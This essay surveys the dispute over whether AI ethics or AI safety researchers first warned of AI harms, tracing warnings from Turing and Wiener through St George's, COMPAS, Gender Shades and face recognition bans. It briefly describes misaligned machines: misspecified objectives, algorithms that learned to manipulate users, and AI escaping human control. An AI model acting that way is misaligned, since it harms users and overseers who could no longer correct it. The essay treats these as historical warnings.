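# AI ethics researchers' claim to have warned first about AI harms

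## Two rival claims to have warned first

Researchers who study the social effects of AI, such as discrimination and surveillance, say they warned of its dangers years before 2023, when warnings that AI might wipe out humanity became front-page news. They also say that technology companies ignored or punished them, and that other people then got the credit. Those who fear extinction similarly say that experts on their side warned for decades that machines might escape human control, but governments paid little attention.

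The two accounts came into conflict in early May 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a 75-year-old pioneer of neural networks (the technique on which today's chatbots run), had left Google to speak more freely. The New York Times put his warning on its front page on 2 May under the headline "He Warns of Risks of AI He Helped Create", according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). He had told the newspaper that it was hard to see how anyone could stop bad actors from misusing the technology, as Fortune (2023) reported. He also no longer thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away.

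Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging company Signal and a former Google employee, answered on Twitter. She was annoyed that women who "rang the AI alarm years ago" had suffered retaliation for it, though she did not deny that AI poses risks. She named Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had both led Google's research team on AI ethics and lost those jobs in 2020 and 2021. In *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, Thalen quoted her alongside other users who made the same complaint.

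### What each side says

The warning about losing control of AI is the older of the two. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that people should expect machines to take control once AI had outgrown "our feeble powers". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cited this prediction to a US Senate subcommittee (*AI Regulation*, 2023) and added, "We have ignored this warning." Russell argues that engineers give machines objectives but tend to specify them badly, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His small-scale example is social media algorithms, which companies trained to maximise clicks and which learned to do so by manipulating users. If a machine with a bad objective is also more capable than the people around it, they may be unable to correct the mistake.

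Russell had said much the same in 2014, together with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. Policymakers tend to dismiss such concerns as speculative, according to an article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, which quotes the 2014 warning. The article supports this dismissal for now, on the grounds that other AI problems are more urgent. So this side can also complain that nobody listened, and it has kept campaigning. In October 2025, a group of public figures including AI pioneers and Prince Harry called on companies to stop pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*).

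The ethics researchers' claim concerns harms that deployed systems already cause. They also start from how engineers build systems, but they focus on the data and the people rather than the objective. A system learns from records that over-represent some groups and demean others. Companies and public agencies then use it to rank job applicants, direct police patrols or match faces, and the people it misjudges often have no way to refuse or appeal. Gebru told Rolling Stone India that she had been "yelling about this for a long time" as part of a movement more than a decade old. Her side also objects that several of those who gave the warnings lost their jobs, a grievance with no close match in the 1951 story.

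The two sides mostly warned about different harms, so both can be right about their own history. Their claims compete directly only where they named the same harm, or where public attention to one side's warnings reduces attention to the other's. Hinton was not the first to warn in either history. By his own account, "a few people" already believed that machines could become smarter than humans when he still thought the prospect was remote.

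### Two fields, and the people between them

AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability, transparency, labour, surveillance and other social effects of automated systems. AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems, especially very capable future ones, from causing serious or catastrophic harm. Some of them work on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

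According to Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, AI ethics and AI safety both took their present form in the mid-2010s, though both have older roots. AI ethics grew out of the study of technology and society, and gained momentum when deployed systems began to do documented harm. AI safety drew on Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated a future general-purpose AI as an existential risk. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that when a system fails, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to suspect that the system has absorbed historical inequities and now applies them on a larger scale.

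The fields also publish in different places. AI ethics has two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, which both began in 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and many of its newest results appear as preprints and blog posts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers from the two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, gathered partly from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Words such as "injustice" and "recourse" appeared almost only in the ethics papers. Almost all the discussion of catastrophic risk and of backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model, was in the safety papers. Both groups wrote about explaining how systems reach their outputs, unreliable benchmarks, and weak governance.

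The two fields seldom argue with each other in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged from the other field's positions. Only 32 papers attacked the other field's framing outright, and the share was more than four times as high among ethics papers (1.48 percent) as among safety papers (0.34 percent). A language model did the first round of scoring, and its agreement with the two researchers was modest before they reconciled their differences, so the figures for the smallest categories are rough. The 95.4 percent figure is high enough that the main finding would hold even with considerable error. It suggests that the quarrel over who warned first takes place mainly in newspapers, interviews and social media. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas relied heavily on such sources to document the quarrel, and concluded that the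 picture of two opposed camps is in many ways false.

The careers of individual researchers partly support that conclusion. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors from the same field. But of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had published both safety and ethics work, 27 percent only safety work, and 22 percent only ethics work. The mixed category is generous, because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword and a single paper with a term from the other list puts an author in it. Even so, it is hard to describe these researchers as two opposing camps.

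Some of the best-known figures don't fit neatly into either camp. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, had spoken for years about biased data, lost jobs and automated weapons before he joined the 2023 call for a pause in AI development, as Fortune (2023) noted. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, warned the Senate of human extinction and also put bias at the top of his list of risks from current systems. Hinton made his name building neural networks and belonged to neither field.

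The boundary between AI ethics and AI safety is disputed, and any claim about which field warned first depends on where it is drawn. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety. By that definition, a study of biased face recognition is AI safety research, and the ethics researchers are among the field's early members. They also show that safety researchers often treat such work as marginal.

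### Four claims in one

Whittaker summarised the ethics researchers' complaint in a May 2023 interview with Fast Company, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She said the earliest and most specific concerns had generally come from women, particularly Black women and women of colour, who seemed "easy to ignore". In her account, people believed the news once they were "hearing it from the father", a reference to Hinton's nickname, the godfather of AI. She also said his talk of superintelligent machines distracted from harms already under way. Her complaint contains four claims that each need a different kind of evidence: the ethics researchers were first, others ignored them, the credit went elsewhere, and talk of extinction crowded out their subject.

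Publication dates can settle who warned first if the warnings are about the same harm. A 2018 paper on face recognition would predate a 2023 warning about face recognition, but comparing its date with that of a 2023 warning about superintelligence would not be useful.

The evidence for whether a warning was ignored is what its audience did next, such as whether newspapers covered it, legislators held hearings or a company changed its product. "Ignored" can mean either that people failed to notice a warning or that they noticed it and declined to act. Whether people were punished for giving warnings is a separate question. Whittaker says that Google forced her out in 2019, while the company says that she chose to leave.

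Deciding who deserves credit for a warning requires comparing the texts. An earlier author has a grievance if a later speaker repeats their warning and the press reports it as new. If the later speaker says something different, the complaint must be about priorities, that the press chose the less important story.

The last claim is the hardest to test, because it is about cause and effect. It is usually called the distraction argument, and it holds that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or political will from present harms. Roytburg and Miller describe its premise as a finite supply of talent, funding and attention. To support it, someone would have to show that concern for present harms fell, or grew more slowly, because concern about extinction rose. People outside AI ethics make the argument too. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, told the Associated Press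 in 2023 that extinction scenarios were harmful to practical policy work, though he has a commercial interest in saying so because his company sells AI systems. Gebru was still pressing the point in October 2026, when she said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that extinction claims were overblown and that the real development was "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules meant to restrain them.

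Gebru's case shows how the claim to have been punished can hold while the claim to have been ignored fails. In December 2020 she lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, systems trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. Google maintains that she resigned. Even if her account is right and the company punished her, it does not follow that people ignored her. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people elsewhere had signed a petition against her dismissal (MIT Technology Review, 2020). The petition concerned her treatment, so it does not prove that the signatories had understood the paper's argument. But Google had certainly noticed the paper, since it had asked its employees to take their names off it.

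The control side's case is also mixed. If Russell is right, Turing warned early and governments ignored him. But Turing has received credit, since a witness quoted him by name to the Senate.

### What makes a warning checkable

Anyone can claim after a disaster that they saw it coming, but readers can test the claim if the warning has four features: a date, a named harm, an addressee and a stated condition. The date shows when the person gave the warning, and a public document is better evidence of this than a memory. Naming the harm lets readers check whether it happened. The addressee, such as a company or a legislature, is whoever could have acted and therefore might have ignored the warning. Readers can use the condition, such as "if you deploy this system without changing it", to judge when to expect the harm and when its absence would count against the person who warned.

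The study of commercial face-analysis software that Joy Buolamwini and Gebru published in 2018 does well on this test. They reported that the programs misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women in up to 34.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. The warning was most obviously for the companies that sold the programs, and they could repeat the measurements themselves. It applied if programs trained on too few dark faces stayed in use. Rolling Stone India moves quickly from these figures to the wrongful arrests of Black people in Detroit, but those arrests followed from software that matches a face to a name, and Buolamwini and Gebru had tested software that guesses gender. The arrests therefore fit the general warning about face recognition better than they fit the specific result.

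In his 1951 sentence, Turing specified a harm and the condition for it, but he did not address anyone with the power to act. The condition was so remote at the time that decades without a machine takeover could not count against the warning. Such a warning may be entirely correct, but it cannot establish much of a track record until its condition is met.

Recollections are weaker evidence than either. The information scientist Safiya Noble told the magazine that she had a hunch in 2009 that Google was scanning library books partly to train its language technology. The hunch may have been shrewd. Google has said that its models learn from public web data, but it has not confirmed her theory. Still, an interview from 2023 is weak evidence of a warning in 2009. The same applies to anyone who now remembers worrying about superintelligence as a student.

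### Priority disputes

A priority dispute is a quarrel over who was first to make a discovery or, in the case of AI, to give a warning. Scientists have had such disputes for centuries, and the sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard account of them in his 1957 paper *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*. His examples included Newton's long dispute with Leibniz over the invention of calculus. Merton thought vanity did not adequately explain these quarrels, because some of the scientists at the centre of them were modest people who stayed out of the argument, such as the painfully shy chemist Henry Cavendish, while friends and bystanders with nothing to gain argued for them.

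Merton looked for the cause in the rules of science. A published discovery belongs to everyone, but the scientist who made it keeps the recognition, which is almost the only property right scientists have in their work. Someone who takes that recognition breaks a rule the whole community depends on, so onlookers grow indignant. Scientists are also expected to be humble, so those who claim their due look grasping. In a later paper, from 1968, Merton described a related tendency, which he called the Matthew effect, for famous scientists to receive more credit than obscure ones for comparable work.

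Much of Merton's account fits the events of May 2023. Many of those who objected to Hinton's coverage were defending Gebru and Mitchell rather than themselves, and they wrote as if someone had broken a rule. Whittaker's remark about "the father" comes close to describing the Matthew effect. Merton's account does not by itself show that the complaint was justified, because the bystanders in his examples were sometimes indignant on behalf of the wrong person.

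Warnings also differ from discoveries in that the second person to give a warning may be the one who gets people to act on it, whereas the second person to invent calculus added fairly little to mathematics. Someone who cared only about preventing harm might be glad to see a famous man repeat the message. The ethics researchers reply that Hinton did not repeat theirs, and that recognition has practical consequences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly argue that where people draw an academic field's boundaries helps decide whom the public regards as an expert and whom politicians invite to speak.

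## 1950 to 2019: warnings about discrimination and surveillance, and what followed them

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, warned about both job losses and machines given the wrong purpose decades before AI ethics and AI safety became separate fields. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, that automatic factories could put a great many people out of work. He repeated the warning for general readers the next year in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In 1960 he argued in *Science* that anyone who builds a machine that acts too fast for people to interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He illustrated this with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, as Russell now does with King Midas.

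Within months, Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose program had learned to play draughts, published a refutation of Wiener in the same journal. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and does only what its programmers tell it. Later scholars also kept Wiener's article in circulation. Weckert's anthology *Computer Ethics* reprints it in the part on the history of the subject, close to essays by Joseph Weizenbaum, who appears below. Both fields can therefore claim Wiener as an ancestor.

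The warnings about control began with Turing's 1951 remark and continued with Wiener and I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yudkowsky began writing in 2001 about how to give such a machine goals that are safe for people. In 2003 Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, described a machine that turns the world into paperclips because someone told it to make them. He reached a wide public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. All of them wrote about machines that nobody had built, so their readers could study the problem or fund research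 on it but had no product to repair or withdraw.

### Weizenbaum's case against his own profession

In 1966 Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. Its users' reactions alarmed him. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone, according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*. Some of his colleagues predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he answered that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knew how to make computers wise.

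He wrote in the book that he could see no limit, in principle, to the intelligence a computer might attain. But he thought this intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, because a computer does not grow up among people as a child does. His objection to a machine therapist was therefore moral, and better software would not remove it. He feared that patients would learn to see themselves as objects.

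Weizenbaum's most checkable warning was about speech recognition. According to Downes, a Canadian writer on education, Weizenbaum wanted scientists to refuse two kinds of project: those that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and those with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, such as speech recognition. He thought governments and other large organisations would use it to listen in on telephone calls. As evidence, *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) cites a newspaper report from the previous year that the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service, already used computers to sort the cables and telex messages leaving the country. He inferred that the agency left out telephone calls only because computers could not yet understand speech.

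This warning was dated and named both a harm and a condition, and the condition was later met. In 2015 The Intercept reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency had been converting recorded calls into searchable text for years. Weizenbaum was less accurate about cost. Lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, *And finally …*, list among his objections that such a system might cost too much even for a large hospital, but phones now include one.

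Leaders of Weizenbaum's field did not ignore his book, but they disagreed with it, attacked him in print and carried on with their research. McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed the book as a product of "new left" politics and suggested that quarrels over jobs at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum called these tactics indecent. *The New York Times* covered the feud in 1977, and some opponents called him a "carbon-based chauvinist", as *The New Republic* recounts. He kept his post at MIT until he retired in 1988.

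### The admissions program at St George's

In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, a British public body, found St George's Hospital Medical School in London guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in a case centred on a computer program. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, explained how the program worked. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wanted to save work in choosing candidates for interview and to make the choices more consistent. He studied how the selection panel graded applicants and adjusted his program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90 to 95 percent with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

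The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities got worse scores regardless of their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview for this reason. Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program reproduced the staff's existing bias and added none of its own. They also noted that 12 percent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at the nearby Westminster medical school, so selection by hand elsewhere may well have been worse.

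In 1984, two years before the case began, a junior administrator at the school named William Evans warned about the program. Joe Collier, one of the two lecturers who later reported the school, describes this in a blog post, *A racist episode* (Collier, 2020). Evans's manager told him to keep the matter confidential, partly so that Collier would not hear of it. Collier found out by chance in 1986, when he passed Evans's open door and saw the program running. He asked Evans to enter the same candidate twice. The candidate scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. Franglen came in, and when Collier told him that the program was illegal, he replied that it used to be worse.

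Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission the next day. Other staff then shunned Collier and told him that he had lost any chance of a professorship, though he became a professor some years later and eventually received a public apology. He wrote his account 34 years later and dates the discovery to November 1986, while the editorial dates the report to December. But the editorial, written at the time, confirms his main point, because it records that the Commission criticised staff who had known about the bias and failed to report it.

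The school suppressed the warning of 1984 and acted on the complaint of 1986 only once a regulator had the evidence. It then cooperated with the inquiry and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The Commission could have served a formal notice on the school but chose not to. Dropping the program did not end the discrimination it had copied. Hansard (1998) records a member of the House of Lords asking the government in December 1998 what it would do about a new report on discrimination in medical school entry. The technical mistake also recurred. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool that learned from ten years of mostly male applications and marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

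### Gandy's sorting machine and three kinds of bias

In *The Panoptic Sort* (1993), Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, described the same process as at St George's, but across a whole economy. He took the word "panoptic" from the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. Zimmer (2006), in *Panoptic sorting…with a twist of lime*, quotes Gandy's definition of the sort, in which organisations collect, process and share information about people's daily lives and use it to control their access to goods and services. An organisation first identifies a person, then puts them into a class, then assesses what that class is worth.

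Gandy wrote that companies were coming to treat the poor, "and especially poor people of color", as damaged goods. *A Turn to Gandy From Inside The Panoptic Sort* (Virgilio, 2022) quotes the passage. He worried most about how hard it would be for people to leave a category once a company had put them in it, and less about the loss of privacy. He also expected targeted messages to break up the public sphere, so that people would see different versions of it depending on their profiles.

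Gandy wanted scholars and the public to pay attention to surveillance by private companies, as he told the Annenberg School for Communication in *The Panoptic Sort*, an interview about the book's second edition. Scholars did respond. Crawford (2022), in *Lessons From The Panoptic Sort*, describes carrying her copy of the book from Australia to the United States, and Virgilio lists several well-known later books that build on it. Gandy did not think the system could be reformed, and he advised critics to raise doubts and talk to the engineers. Crawford concludes that this was not enough. In the interview, Gandy says that surveillance has gone beyond anything he could have imagined in 1993.

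Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave designers something more practical in their 1996 article *Bias in Computer Systems*. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Both halves of the definition matter, because an occasional error is not systematic, and a bank that refuses loans to people who never repay them is not unfair. They then sorted bias by where it comes from:

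- Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who commission and build a system. The St George's program is a clear case.
- Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment or the method. If an airline booking screen shows only a few flights at a time, travel agents will mostly book those, and an arbitrary sorting rule becomes an advantage for some airlines.
- Emergent bias appears only after release, when the users or their circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind.

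"Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, called on engineers to treat freedom from bias as a standard of quality, alongside reliability and accuracy. Applying that standard requires measuring bias, which few people outside the companies building the systems did until the 2010s.

### Measuring search engines and advertisements

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, tested online advertising for racial discrimination in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013). She searched for 2,184 full names on two websites that carried Google's advertisements, using first names given mainly to Black babies or mainly to white babies. Some of the advertisements offered public records in neutral words, and others suggested that the person had an arrest record. According to Privacy International's summary, *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement*,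 searches for Black-identifying names were 25 percent more likely to bring up an arrest advertisement from the company Instant Checkmate.

Sweeney measured the difference but could not explain it. Either the advertiser or Google might have chosen the wording based on the name. An article in the AI Incident Database describes how the difference could also have arisen without either company intending it. If Google's system began by showing the advertisements at random and users clicked more often on the arrest version beside Black names, the system would learn to show it there. Both companies denied racial profiling, and Google did not open its system to outsiders. The warning still reached a regulator when the US Federal Trade Commission made Sweeney its chief technologist in 2014.

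Safiya Noble's book on search results, *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), grew out of searches she had made from about 2009, when the query "black girls" returned mainly pornography. She published the finding in a magazine in 2012. By that autumn Google had changed its ranking and pornography no longer led the results, though similar results still came up for Latina and Asian girls. Noble collected and interpreted examples, so her book cannot show how often such results appeared. It also leaves open whether Google changed its ranking in response to her. The examples do establish, with dates, that the harm existed. Unlike her 2009 hunch about library books, which she recalled in 2023, this warning was in print at the time.

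Engineers were finding similar patterns in language software. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2016 that a widely used tool, which represents words as lists of numbers, completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". That result is a forerunner of the warnings about large language models. Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) brought the general argument to many readers, with cases from schools, lending and welfare offices.

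### "Machine Bias" and the mathematics of fairness

The best-known dispute of the decade was about COMPAS, a score made by the company Northpointe that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. In 2016 four journalists published *Machine Bias* in ProPublica. They had obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants had received a higher-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, 28 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants had received a lower-risk label.

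In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe (later renamed Equivant) "unequivocally" rejected the charge of racial bias. It argued that a score meant the same thing for everyone, since about 60 percent of defendants labelled higher risk went on to reoffend, whether they were Black or white. ProPublica accepted this figure, so the two sides agreed on most of the numbers but disagreed about which of them measured fairness.

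An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose that a court scores 100 white and 100 Black defendants, with these results:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffended | 24 | 36 |
| High risk, did not reoffend | 16 | 24 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 18 | 12 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 42 | 28 |

Among defendants labeled high-risk, 24 of 40 white defendants and 36 of 60 Black defendants reoffended. That is 60 percent in both groups, so the score is fair by Northpointe's measure. But it is unfair by ProPublica's measure, because among defendants who did not reoffend, 16 of 58 white defendants (28 percent) and 24 of 52 Black defendants (46 percent) had been labeled high-risk.

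No adjustment can fix this while the two groups reoffend at different rates. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved it in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published a closely related proof the same year. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of high-risk labels that turn out correct, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly labels high risk. Then

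FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting people. A share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group reoffended and was labelled high-risk. Multiplying that share by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share wrongly labelled high-risk, and dividing by 1 − *p* gives FPR, the wrong labels as a share of the people who did not reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV but different *p*, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR, unless the high-risk labels are never wrong, in which case FPR is zero for both groups.

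The proof does not show that COMPAS is fair, because it does not establish which kind of equality a court should want. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate. Measuring *p* is also difficult, because ProPublica and Northpointe could observe new arrests or charges but not new crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, policing accounts for part of the difference in *p*.

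ProPublica mistakenly kept some reoffenders it had followed for less than two years, while dropping non-reoffenders it had followed for less than two years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the corrected reoffending rate at 36.2 percent instead of 45.1. The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the article's main finding holds.

In July 2016, less than two months after the article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could keep consulting COMPAS scores at sentencing, but only if the scores came with a written warning that studies had raised questions about whether they were fair to minority offenders.

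### "Gender Shades", step by step

Buolamwini, then at MIT, and Gebru, then at Microsoft, began their study of gender-guessing software by examining the photographs other researchers used for testing. In one collection, which the US government released in 2015 and meant to be diverse, 79.6 percent of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4 percent were darker-skinned women. A program could misidentify the gender of nearly all of those women and still be more than 95 percent accurate overall.

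For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments have many women and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist rated each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the three darkest as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through programs that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold to the public. The table gives the percentage of faces that each program got wrong, and its last column gives the results of a later test of darker-skinned women.

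| Company | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 17.0 |

The programs look fairly accurate in the column for all faces. Splitting the results only by gender or only by skin type would also have hidden much of the problem, because Face++ made almost no mistakes on darker-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set but accounted for at least 61 percent of each program's errors.

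A difference in photo quality between the African and European portraits cannot explain the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using the South African portraits alone, which were as sharp as the European ones and included people of both skin groups. Microsoft's program made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women in these portraits, but misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women. Skin colour may still not be the direct cause. The programs may have learned from too few faces with certain features, hairstyles or make-up that are associated with darker skin. The test also used only the two gender labels that the companies offered, and its well-lit, front-facing portraits were easier to classify than most real photographs.

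Buolamwini and Gebru credited earlier researchers who had measured unequal errors in face software. Brendan Klare and colleagues, one of them from the FBI, had reported in 2012 that face recognition worked less well on women, Black people and young adults. Clare Garvie and colleagues at Georgetown University had shown in 2016 that police face recognition networks covered at least 117 million Americans and were almost unregulated. Buolamwini and Gebru added measurements of errors by skin type and gender together, and they named the companies. Their introduction also warned that someone could be "wrongfully accused of a crime" after software matched the wrong face to security footage with high confidence, a more specific warning than the one about gender guessing.

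Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then tested whether naming the companies had made a difference. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), they repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the earlier audit had left out. They found that all three of the original companies had released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for the same group was 31.37 percent, and Kairos's was 22.50 percent.

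The comparison suggests that publicity worked, because the companies that nobody had named performed much as the others had a year earlier. It doesn't prove this, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they may also have improved from a worse start. The three named companies also knew what kind of test to prepare for. IBM's program still misjudged about one in six darker-skinned women.

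### The warnings in order of date

The next table sorts the warnings by harm. It leaves out O'Neil and Eubanks, whose books cover several harms at once.

| Harm | Who warned, and when | Whom they addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses from automation | Wiener, 1949 and 1950 | A union leader, then general readers |
| Loss of control over machines | Turing, 1951 | A lecture audience |
| | Wiener, 1960 | Scientists |
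| | Good, 1965 | Computer scientists |
| | Yudkowsky, from 2001 | AI researchers and readers online |
| | Bostrom, 2003 and 2014 | Philosophers, then general readers |
| Machines in work that needs human care | Weizenbaum, 1976 | Fellow computer scientists and general readers |
| Automated eavesdropping | Weizenbaum, 1976 | The same |
| Discriminatory selection | Evans, 1984 | His manager |
| | Burke and Collier, 1986 | Their dean and two public bodies |
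| Surveillance and sorting by companies | Gandy, 1993 | Scholars and the public |
| Bias in computer systems generally | Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996 | Designers |
| Racial bias in advertisements and search | Sweeney, 2013; Noble, 2012 and 2018 | Researchers, then general readers |
| Sexist associations in language software | Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2016 | AI researchers |
| Unequal errors in criminal risk scores | ProPublica, 2016 | Courts and the public |
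| Unequal errors in face software | Klare and colleagues, 2012 | Face recognition engineers |
| | Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018 | The companies that sold it |
| Unregulated face recognition by police | Garvie and colleagues, 2016 | Police and legislators |

Turing and Wiener warned about loss of control decades before anyone in AI ethics. Evans's complaint about discrimination came 17 years before Yudkowsky's first work on safe goals, which concerned a different harm. Several of the people with the best claims to have warned first belonged to neither AI ethics nor AI safety, including Evans, an administrator, and Klare, an engineer who built face recognition systems.

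The intended readers also changed. Before 2010, most of these authors wrote for readers who had little power to act on their warnings. The auditors of the 2010s wrote about named products, which makes it possible to see what the people responsible for those products did next.

### What companies, cities and police did

In January 2019 Amazon objected that Raji and Buolamwini had tested how well its product, Rekognition, guessed gender, whereas police used it to match faces. It also said that they had used an old version, and that its own test of a newer one had produced no false matches at the 99 percent confidence threshold it recommended to police. Amazon was right that guessing gender and matching faces are different tasks. Its argument about the threshold was weaker, because a sheriff's office in Oregon that it had presented as a model customer told reporters that it did not use one.

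That spring dozens of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter that defended the audit and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. In May 2019 a proposal to halt sales to governments won 2.4 percent of the vote among Amazon's shareholders. Amazon disputed the audit's findings and kept selling Rekognition.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, soon ran the test that Amazon said was the relevant one. In December 2019 it published results for 189 face-matching algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million photographs. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The most accurate ones showed much smaller differences, so the fault was not inevitable. Some algorithms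 from Asian developers did well on Asian faces, which suggests that training data was part of the cause. Amazon had not submitted its product, but the results confirmed the general warning about face recognition on far more data than Buolamwini and Gebru had.

San Francisco had already banned its police and other departments from using face recognition in May 2019. Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley followed within the year, and Boston and Portland in 2020. New Orleans also passed a ban in December 2020 but loosened it in 2022. The bans went further than the audits. A company could respond to an audit by fixing its system's errors, but many supporters of the bans opposed even a perfectly accurate system as a tool of mass surveillance.

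In June 2020, IBM told Congress that it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police until there was a national law on it. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely. The three announcements came within four days, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. The audits had been public for more than a year by then, so the protests over his murder probably prompted the companies to act when they did, and the audits explain why they restricted face recognition in particular.

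These withdrawals did little for the people police were arresting. In February 2019 police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, after a false match, and he spent ten days in jail. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurred image of a man stealing watches. The state police had bought the software from DataWorks Plus, a smaller company that used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. Neither NEC nor Rank One joined the suspensions. Buolamwini and Gebru had not tested their algorithms, though NIST had in 2019.

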